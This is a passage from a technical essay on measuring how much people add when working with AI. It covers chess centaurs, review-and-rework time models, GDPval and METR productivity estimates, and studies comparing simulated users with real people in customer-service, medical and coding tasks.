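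The dates after that are disputed. *Cyborg evals* gives centaurs an advantage from 2005 to 2007, calls the years from 2010 to 2017 contested, and finds no advantage from 2017, when the program AlphaZero appeared. Some players of correspondence chess, who have days for each move and may consult programs, believe they still add something. In *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant quotes Jon Edwards, then the world champion, as saying that computers do not plan well. Edwards had once spent 38 moves forcing an opponent to advance a single pawn, which he said no computer would find. Another participant replied that Edwards won only two games in the championship final, one because the opponent entered the wrong move and the other because the opponent quit, and that all the other games were draws.

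Draws were less of a problem before programs became strong. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes a 1996 North American tournament that its author won with nine more wins than losses. When almost every game is a draw, results barely reflect a small human contribution. Correspondence tournaments also have no AI-only condition, because every entrant is a person with a computer. The LessWrong discussion includes a proposal to test this by having Edwards's own set-up play an unmodified program operated by a novice.

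Choosing between programs may no longer need a person either. Shoresh combined a chess program with another that imitates human moves, and trained a network to recognise which of them had the advantage in a given position. The network did this better than a chess expert. Marginal Revolution cites a system that switches between as many as ten programs and plays better than AlphaZero alone.

Uplift can grow while the human contribution falls to zero. Suppose the AI-only score in the earlier example rises from 55 to 75, and the person accepts whatever the AI produces. The team then scores 75, so uplift rises from 30 to 35 and the human contribution falls from 15 to zero. Luo and colleagues describe the need for human help as relative to the model, so any published figure should name the model and the date. But chess is a poor guide to work in which people set the goal, because its rules and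 aim stay fixed. The library's developer, for example, changed the aim partway through.

### Review and rework

In many jobs the output has to reach a fixed standard, and what varies is how long that takes. The evaluator can then hold Y constant and calculate the human hours. Suppose a job takes H hours by hand. With AI, a person spends R hours reviewing a draft, accepts it with probability p, and otherwise does the whole job by hand. Leaving out the time the AI takes, the expected time is

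T = R + (1 − p)H

With H = 7, R = 1 and p = 0.5, this is 4.5 hours. The AI saves time whenever p exceeds R/H, which here is one in seven.

So far the person only accepts or rejects. Now suppose the person responds to a rejected draft with a correction that takes C hours, reviews the new draft for another R hours and accepts it with probability q:

T = R + (1 − p)[C + R + (1 − q)H]

If the correction takes half an hour and q is 0.7, the expected time is 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 1 + 2.1), or 2.8 hours. The correction saves 1.7 hours per task on average, but the pass rate in an offline test of first drafts would still be 50%.

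Part of that saving comes from having a second draft. If the person had asked for another draft with the same 50% chance of passing, the expected time would have been 3.25 hours, so the correction itself saves 0.45 hours. The saving also depends on how well the AI uses the correction. A second model with the same first-draft pass rate but a q of only 0.3 would need 4.2 hours, even though the two models would have the same offline score.

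OpenAI made a similar calculation for GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated the time for trying a model once and then doing the job by hand if necessary as

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes and w is the rate at which expert graders preferred its work to a human expert's. On the 220 tasks in the analysis, H averaged 404 minutes, based on experts' own reports that other experts had checked. R averaged 109 minutes, taken from how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it.

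GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, produced its work 90 times as fast as the experts. Once Patwardhan and colleagues included review and rework, the speed-up fell to 1.12 times with one attempt, and to 1.39 times if the person kept requesting new drafts until one was good enough. GPT-4o, an older model with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the experts to 0.87 times their normal speed with one attempt and 0.46 times with repeated attempts, because each attempt added a review that usually ended in rejection.

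These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the formula also shows what would increase the speed-up from a better model. If GPT-5 had needed no time, the speed-up would have risen only from 1.12 to 1.14, whereas halving the review time would have raised it to 1.32. Even with a model that won every comparison, the speed-up would have been limited to about 3.6, because somebody would still have spent 109 minutes checking each result. As win rates rise, human checking therefore takes up a larger share of the total time.

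Some of the formula's assumptions understate the benefit of AI. It assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success and needs a full review, although, as Patwardhan and colleagues note, a real person would adjust the prompt and review faster with practice. It also counts any draft that does not beat an expert's work as a failure, when a usable draft might be enough. Graders most often described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but inferior. However, the tasks came with all the necessary context, which overstates the benefit. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse.

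The formula also assumes that the reviewer is always right. In practice, GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so some bad drafts would probably get through. Suppose the reviewer misses a share m of the bad drafts, and each one costs D hours to put right later. The expected time for the simple workflow becomes

T = R + (1 − p)(1 − m)H + (1 − p)mD

If the reviewer in the seven-hour example misses one bad draft in ten, the time up to acceptance falls from 4.5 hours to 4.15, because fewer jobs go back for rework. A study that measured time only up to acceptance would therefore find that careless review makes the team faster. Including later repairs, the average time per job is 4.15 + 0.05D hours, where D is the number of hours needed to repair a missed error. If D is 57, the team averages seven hours per job, the same as working without AI.

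Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Graders classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. If 61% of its drafts failed, catastrophic mistakes would affect nearly 2% of all tasks. In the extreme case where reviewers missed all of them, losing an average of about 47 hours to each would cancel the time saved by making a single attempt at each task.

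### From part of a job to the whole job

Even an accurate estimate for one kind of task does not show how much faster a whole job gets. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Researchers also do much besides coding, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results.

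In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a note on what eightfold code output would imply for a researcher's total output. The note gives Kwa's own view, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it. Its simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard model in economics:

Y = q_c^β × q_o^(1−β)

Here q_c is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of all other output, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor M and other output stays the same, total output rises by a factor M^β, which is the uplift expressed as a ratio. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, so eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research output.

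Cobb-Douglas makes a particular assumption about how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function lets that vary:

Y = [β q_c^ρ + (1 − β) q_o^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

with both quantities measured relative to their levels before AI. The elasticity σ describes how easily one kind of work replaces the other. When σ is close to zero, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is high, they are like butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1.

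Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time so as to produce the most research. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, the rise in total output U is

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Anthropic did not publish g, but Kwa shows that code output equals g^σ/U^(σ−1). Setting this expression equal to eight gives both g and U at each value of σ.

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Rise in total output |
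|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding once AI makes coding faster. Producing eight times the code then requires a very large speed-up per hour, and the time saved goes into other research. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same output.

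These effects cancel as completely as they do partly by luck. Kwa finds that, near σ = 1, the sensitivity of U to σ is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is e² (about 7.4), and eight happens to be close to that. By the same equations, if code output were 30 times the old level, total output would rise about 3.5 times with σ at 0.5 and 7.0 times with σ at 1.5. Anyone who reuses the method as code output grows will need a separate estimate of σ.

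The estimate is more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and says a fuller analysis should vary it. Cobb-Douglas gives a rise of 1.9 times with a coding share of 30% and 4.3 times with a share of 70%. A laboratory could narrow this range considerably by checking how its researchers spent their time before AI.

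AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, so Kwa also divided code into low-stakes and high-stakes code. In one version, researchers had spent half their coding time on each, and AI made them 22.6 times as fast at low-stakes code and 2.8 times as fast at high-stakes code. Total output was then 2.5 times as high. It was 2.3 to 2.7 times as high across the mixtures Kwa considered plausible.

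The more serious objections concern the eightfold figure. AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added more lines when AI was allowed, by a factor somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57. Dividing Anthropic's figure by these factors and applying Cobb-Douglas gives research output between 1.8 and 2.6 times the old level. The correction may differ for current models. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the recent growth, because output per person rose from 2.5 to eight times the old level after AI was already writing most of the code.

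People also use AI to write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Anthropic reports that Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have assigned a person to spend four years on them, so the time saved is a poor measure of what the fixes were worth. Epoch AI, a research institute, treats its own estimates of time saved as an upper bound for this reason. METR (2026) surveyed AI users and asked about value and speed separately.

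CES allows for some of this, because each extra line of code is worth less when other work is scarce. But it assumes that people stop coding when something else would be more useful. Kwa concedes that researchers might keep coding because doing it with AI is fun, or because their employer encourages it. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, quoted in the note, finds a doubling of researcher output plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Under Cobb-Douglas, research output then rises by a factor of only about 1.6.

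After considering these objections, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times. This could also be too low, because the model includes no speed-up outside coding. If AI increased other output by 30%, the Cobb-Douglas figure would be 3.2 times. A doubling is plausible on the published evidence, but the value of the code is more uncertain than the range in the CES table suggests.

Making researchers faster speeds up research by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on researchers' speed to the power 0.55 and on computing to the power 0.45. With computing unchanged, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would make research about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had increased its overall pace by well under a factor of two.

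None of this measures the human contribution. In the Cobb-Douglas version, total output is zero if nobody does the non-coding work, and the model assumes that only people do it. It therefore assumes that AI alone would produce nothing. To find out how much AI could do unaided, an evaluator would have to give it the whole job, including the choice of experiments, and score the result.

### The quantity each decision needs

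| Decision | Quantity to measure |
|---|---|
| Should staff have access to AI? | Uplift, with review and rework included in the time |
| Should a person stay involved in work the AI can already do? | Human contribution, compared with the cost of the person's time |
| How long should people spend reviewing each result? | Marginal value of a human minute, including the cost of errors they would catch |
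| Which tasks should go to the AI first? | Acceptance rate for each kind of task, compared with review time divided by time by hand |
| Which model will help the staff most? | Team score with each model, using comparable people, time and computing |
| Can the AI work unattended? | AI-only score at several computing budgets, and the cost of its worst errors |
| Could the AI help a novice do something dangerous? | Uplift for novices, starting from what they can do unaided |
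| How much faster will a whole laboratory work? | Rise in the value of total output, allowing for work that AI does not speed up and for limits on computing |

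## Using a simulated person and checking it against real ones

Most of these quantities require a team score, which many evaluators estimate with simulated users. But when researchers replaced the simulated users with real people, success rates fell by as much as 14 points in a customer-service test and by more than 25 points in a medical one.

### Goal, persona and stopping rule

To simulate a user, a designer gives a language model a goal and hides it from the agent under test. In tau-bench, a widely used benchmark of customer-service tasks, the goal is a short instruction. One simulated customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no clicky keyboard is also backlit and full-sized, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent has to learn this through conversation, follow the shop's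 policies and change the right entries in a database.

The prompt may also include a persona, a description of how the user behaves. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) drew some personas at random from a pool that included "Be Impatient". Finally, the simulation needs a stopping rule. In their experiments, a conversation ended when the simulated user produced a special marker or after five exchanges, and 91% of the real conversations in their data fit within that limit.

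Simulated users for coding need a more elaborate design, because developers often say nothing while the agent works. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, built simulated users from 109 recorded coding sessions. After each of the agent's turns, the simulator receives a summary of what the agent did and either sends a message or, by default, stays silent. It raises the original developer's complaints only if the new agent's work warrants them, which avoids the problem of recorded replies that no longer fit.

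A simulated user can also grade the agent by filling in the survey a customer would complete afterwards. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats interacting with the agent and grading it as separate roles, because a simulator may resemble people in one role but not the other.

### Customer service with 451 people

Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customers in all 165 of tau-bench's airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three people attempted each task, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulated users, each based on a different language model.

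Tau-bench scores a run automatically, mainly by comparing the final database with the expected one. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. An evaluator who relied on that simulator would overstate the human contribution by 14.2 points.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier partly by revealing information early. In one retail task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the real person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later could not say which order the purifier was in. A simulated customer based on GPT-4o answered in full sentences and said, without being asked, that it had forgotten the order number. Once the agent had found the order, the simulated customer confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in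 a single message. The person took eight turns and the simulated customer took three.

Simulated customers were also more polite than real ones. Words such as "please" and "sorry" appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 15.3% of people's. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's.

Simulated users pushed back less when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation, and the person replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. In the simulated version, the agent pointed out that a booking was not for the trip the customer had described. The customer apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway. Across all conversations, users simulated by GPT-4o changed their approach or request in 19.1% of turns, against 8.4% for people. Zhou and colleagues counted these changes by matching words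 in every turn, not only in turns that followed a mistake. The counts therefore show that simulated and real users behaved differently overall, but only selected examples link that difference to the agent's errors.

Simulated users rated the experience too generously. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. However, it graded task completion slightly more strictly than people did.

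People also disagreed with the automatic score. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. A customer cannot see the database and may leave satisfied after the agent has changed the wrong entry. The automatic check can reject a valid alternative solution, and it gives the same pass to a completed exchange and a correct refusal. Because 63.6% and 77.8% are both automatic scores, the gap in the share of satisfied customers could be larger or smaller than the gap between them.

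### The User-Sim Index

To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six scores into a User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

D1 covers communication style, D2 how much information the user gives and how early, D3 clarification, and D4 reactions to errors. Each is an average over several measures, such as the share of polite turns. For each measure, the score depends on the simulator's value M and the value H for people:

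Score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For the politeness figures above, this is 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48. ECE stands for expected calibration error. To calculate it, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, found the gap between success with the simulator and success with people at each level, and averaged the gaps. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey ratings match people's.

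The highest-scoring simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1. Its ECE was 0.119, which contributes 88.1 to the index:

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0

When Zhou and colleagues compared separate groups of participants with each other in the same way, the index was 92.7. DeepSeek's average combines uneven scores, including 87.6 for reactions to errors but only 45.1 for communication style.

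A more capable model was not always a better simulator. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 on the index, well below the much smaller GPT-4o mini at 72.1. The index can be a poor guide for an evaluator who only wants to predict success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 overall, but its ECE of 0.081 was the lowest of all 31 simulators and equal to the ECE between two groups of people. Its style was unlike a real customer's, yet the agent succeeded about as often with it as with people at each level of difficulty. When choosing a simulator, it therefore helps to look first at the component that matters for the decision.

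### Trying to fix a simulator with a better prompt

If simulated customers are too polite and forthcoming, the obvious remedy is to change their prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks, instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Original prompt | New prompt |
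|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| ECE | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator's politeness and early disclosure moved closer to the human figures. But it now expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, showed even less emotion than before despite the instruction about frustration, and predicted the agent's success rate less accurately. This was one prompt for one model, and Zhou and colleagues do not conclude that prompting can never work. But the result shows why an evaluator has to repeat the whole comparison after each change, not just check the behaviour the change was supposed to fix.

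The human side of the comparison has limits too. Participants were playing a role, with no refund of their own at stake. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations that a GPT-5 judge rated as good role-play, which may have removed some of the careless or uncooperative behaviour that real customers show. All participants lived in the United States and talked to the same agent. The order of five simulators stayed largely the same with a different agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no new people took part in that test. The tasks were also short, so the study provides little evidence about unwritten knowledge or about trust that changes over weeks. Zhou and colleagues recommend a separate comparison with people for coding, research and clinical work.

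### A good average can hide errors

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with an older agent, GPT-4o, and people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 retail tasks on which the agent's success rate with a simulated user ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, so the simulator looks fairly accurate overall.

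The errors were much larger at particular levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of this may be chance, because Seshadri and colleagues set the difficulty of each task from five simulated runs. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Fresh runs with the same simulator would probably have narrowed the gap on the hardest tasks, though perhaps not closed it.

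Accuracy also depended on who the real users were. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between simulated and real success rates, averaged over the six difficulty levels, was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A firm that checked its simulator only against the first group would overestimate how well the simulator represents the second. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite, its results moved closer to those of the African American Vernacular English, Indian and Kenyan participants, but further from those of the Standard American English and Nigerian participants.

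Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real users, and decided who was at fault in each. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the real ones. They blamed the user alone in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the real ones, where people misunderstood instructions or carried out only part of them. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might concentrate on how the agent carries out requests, when the larger problem is how it deals with confused customers.

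### Ten medical scenarios

The largest gap comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them everyday medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that influenced their choice. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the answers. The study randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search.

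Given the full text of a scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Compared with the control group, they chose the right action about as often and were worse at naming conditions.

The conversations show where information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of them, well below 94.9%, partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. Many people also failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct.

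By the definition used here, the human contribution to naming medical conditions was below −60 points. However, the AI-only score assumes that somebody has already written a clear and complete account of the symptoms, which a real patient doesn't have. The comparison therefore measures how much accuracy is lost between a doctor's description and a layperson's final answer, which is not quite the same as what would happen without the patient involved.

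Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. In the prompt, they told the model that it had no medical knowledge, should write short messages in lay language, and must not invent symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%. The simulation gap was therefore more than 26 percentage points for conditions and more than 13 for actions.

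The simulated patients' scores also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. If they had predicted this perfectly, people would have scored ten points higher on a scenario where the simulated patients scored ten points higher. For the choice of action, people scored only two to three points higher, depending on the model. For conditions, the estimated difference was about zero for GPT-4o and Command R+ and slightly negative for Llama 3. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give no reason to trust the simulation. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never.

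The data date from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Current models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, so the 34.5% should not be used as an estimate for them. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models and real participants. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on triage questions written both like exam questions and like patients' messages. They were responding to a different study, and messages written like a patient's cannot show what real patients would leave out or ignore.

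### Simulators built from real conversations

Simulators may do better if they learn from real users instead of following a description of one. Suh and colleagues tested this by training two copies of a small language model as assistants, changing only the simulated user each copy talked to. One copy talked to a model that had been instructed to act as a user. The other talked to a simulator that had been fine-tuned to imitate messages real people had typed to chatbots.

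In the final test, 283 people did writing tasks and chose between the assistants' replies. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the original assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original 58% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57% of the time. In a separate automatic test, using a larger model for the fine-tuned simulator produced better assistants, but using a larger model for the role-playing simulator gave no clear gain.

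Suh and colleagues tested the two trained assistants with each simulator. The assistants scored almost the same with the role-playing simulator, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100, but 72.9 and 82.5 with the fine-tuned one. People had noticed a difference between the assistants that the role-playing simulator's scores didn't show. Testing with a second, differently built simulator can therefore reveal some of these problems with little effort, before evaluators recruit anyone.

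Fine-tuning does not guarantee realism, however. *UserLM*, another simulator trained on real chatbot conversations, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index and sometimes began a conversation as if it were the customer-service agent. In earlier work, assistants scored lower when tested with *UserLM*, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, presents this as a sign that realistic users expose hidden weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues also found low success rates with specialised simulators, but attributed them to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions. A lower assistant score therefore does not by itself show that the simulated user is more realistic. The training conversations probably need to resemble the work under test. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), small models fine-tuned to imitate customers did well on realism, while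 a larger model given only a prompt scored very low.

The simulated developers in *SWE-Together* come closest to the library example. Four annotators compared real and simulated versions of the same coding sessions and mistook the simulated version for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Stronger agents also needed fewer corrections. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of tasks with an average of 1.4 corrections, and MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% with an average of 2.2.

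But a convincing transcript does not show that the agent would have succeeded as often with the real developer, and Wu and colleagues did not run the new agents with people. Their simulated users cannot interrupt an agent mid-turn, edit files or look at the interface, so the library's simulated developer could not have noticed the irrelevant titles by trying the page. The tasks are also a narrow selection. Only 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions qualified, partly because the method needs a clear goal and a checkable outcome.

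### A checking procedure

Some evidence supports simulation. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work by Kirk and colleagues that found similar effects in participants and their simulated twins. Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for fast, repeatable comparisons, with people completing a smaller set of tasks. The check against real people has to show whether the simulator works for the particular agents, tasks and users being studied.

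Suppose a firm wants to know how often its staff would succeed with a new agent on 1,000 tasks. It runs the simulated user on all of them. It then picks 100 at random, in the same proportions of kind and difficulty as the full set, and has staff do those with the same agent, tools, information and scoring. Difficulty ratings should come from earlier data, to avoid the problem in Seshadri and colleagues' design. The firm can then correct the simulated score by the gap on the shared tasks:

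Estimated team score = S₁₀₀₀ + (H₁₀₀ − S₁₀₀)

S is the success rate with the simulated user, and H is the rate with staff. To estimate H for all tasks, take S for all tasks and add the difference H − S on the tasks done with both. If S is 75% on all tasks and 74% on the shared ones, and H is 62% on the shared ones, the estimate is 75 + (62 − 74), or 63%.

This correction is worthwhile only if simulated and human results tend to rise and fall together from task to task. Let ρ be their correlation. If both vary by about the same amount and the error in the large simulated run is negligible, the standard error of the corrected estimate is √[2(1 − ρ)] times that of the plain human average. For 100 human results with a success rate of 62%, the plain average has a standard error of 4.9 points. With ρ at 0.8, the correction reduces this to 3.1 points. With ρ at 0.5, it makes no difference. With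 ρ at zero, it raises the error to 6.9 points, and the firm would do better to ignore the simulator and report the 62%. The medical results for naming conditions suggest that this can happen in practice.

If the check shows a large gap, the firm may want to adjust the simulator. It should use one group of people for the adjustment and a different group, with different tasks, for the final test. Otherwise it may only teach the simulator to imitate the first group. The final group should also include the kinds of people who will use the system, with separate results for each kind, because an average would hide the difference between a gap of 12 points for one kind of user and 20 for another.

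A firm choosing between agents also needs to know whether their ranking with simulated users holds with real people. Suppose agent A scores 75% and agent B 70% with simulated users, but staff succeed 62% of the time with A and 66% with B. Correcting both simulated scores by the same amount would still rank A first, so the firm has to measure the gap between simulated and human results for each agent. With 100 separate human runs per agent, the difference between two agents' success rates has a standard error of about seven points, which is small enough to confirm a lead of 20 points but not one of five. When the agents are close, the firm needs more human runs or should report a tie.

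Agreement among several simulators cannot replace runs with real people. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines whether simulators share the same errors, and warns that any correction of simulated results also needs checking against human evidence. It cites Hullman and colleagues, who caution that validation on past studies cannot certify performance on new ones. A substantial change to the agent, the tasks or the staff therefore calls for new human runs.

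Finally, the firm should write down which claims the simulator may support. Without any human runs, the firm can report that agent A did better than agent B with this simulated user, and it can use the transcripts to look for faults. If the ranking holds with staff, it can say that A is probably better for similar staff on similar tasks. To state how often staff will succeed, or to give any figure for the human contribution, it needs the corrected score or the human results. A check on short tasks with clear goals does not support claims about a project that lasts for months, or about whether a person would have chosen a better goal.

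## Estimating the human part from recorded work

People who work with AI leave behind transcripts, merged code and opinions about how the work went, so an evaluator can study real people without recruiting them for a new test. But these records do not show how the work would have gone without the AI or without the person. Usually a language model or the person who did the work has to guess, and the guesses are often wrong in a predictable direction.

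### Time saved, estimated from transcripts

Randomised trials of uplift are becoming more expensive because developers lose more by working without AI. In February 2026, METR tried a cheaper method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced the month before. For each person and day it calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

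To estimate the time people spent working with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once even if the person was typing in several sessions. This method needs only timestamps, but it can undercount or overcount the person's time. If a developer types a request at 10:02, studies the agent's work and replies at 10:38, the method counts 20 minutes for what may have been 36 minutes of attention, which makes AI look more useful than it is. If the developer types a one-word approval in each of six windows, the method counts an hour for perhaps a minute's work, which makes AI look less useful than it is. The uncounted reading time could be large. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimated that even non-technical employees would need half their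 working week to read everything their agents produce.

GPT-4o first shortened the transcripts by summarising what the agent did, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful part of the output without AI. It was instructed to exclude work that the user rejected or abandoned, agent setup, and fixes for trivial bugs that such an engineer would not have introduced. In the library example, the estimate would include the time an engineer would need to build the numbered pages but exclude the infinite scroll.

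METR checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own sessions, and one estimated another eight from the resulting code changes and issues. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. This shows that GPT-5's estimates distinguished long tasks from short ones, but doubling all of them would not change the correlation. In most of the 34 cases, GPT-5's estimate was higher than the person's. The human figures were also estimates, since nobody did the tasks again by hand.

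The time savings factors for the seven people ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 after allowing for variation between days. The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR could not establish whether running agents in parallel caused the larger savings.

### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

METR believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower than these factors, partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member reviewed eight of their past code changes and judged that three and a half of them would not have happened without AI. These accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. METR's staff also specialise, so without AI they would have done many of their tasks faster than a generic experienced engineer.

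GPT-5 also had trouble recognising failure. It tended to count the work as successful if the user left without complaining. Because it read each transcript separately, it could not detect when a new session was a second attempt at the same job. Anthropic's study of coding sessions had a related problem. Managers reached verified success slightly more often than software engineers, perhaps partly because managers are more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they wanted.

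As a further check, METR asked several staff members to estimate, over a few days, how much faster Claude Code had made their work. All their estimates were lower than the speedup factors calculated from their transcripts.

The factor also covers only the work people did with Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings with a factor of 1. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 20 hours (16 of coding and 4 of meetings), so the overall factor is 2.5. But this assumes that all 16 hours of coding were worth doing. If the researcher's day before AI was four hours of coding and four of meetings, AI would shorten the same work from eight hours to five, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. The upper bound is "soft" because someone could save more time with AI tools that the transcripts leave out, though METR thinks this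 is unlikely for its own staff.

Even an accurate factor would measure uplift, not the human contribution. In the most extreme session METR examined, the user sent two messages to have an agent assess 23 software tools against a written specification. GPT-5 estimated that the work would have taken 785 minutes without AI, which gave a factor of 196. That factor does not measure how much worse the result would have been without the specification.

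### A version based on merged code

Outsiders can rarely read a company's transcripts, but they can read the code in its public projects. Epoch AI adapted METR's method to the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch used the median estimate. It then added up the hours for each contributor and day. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 had an estimated total of at least 24 hours, compared with 2% a year earlier.

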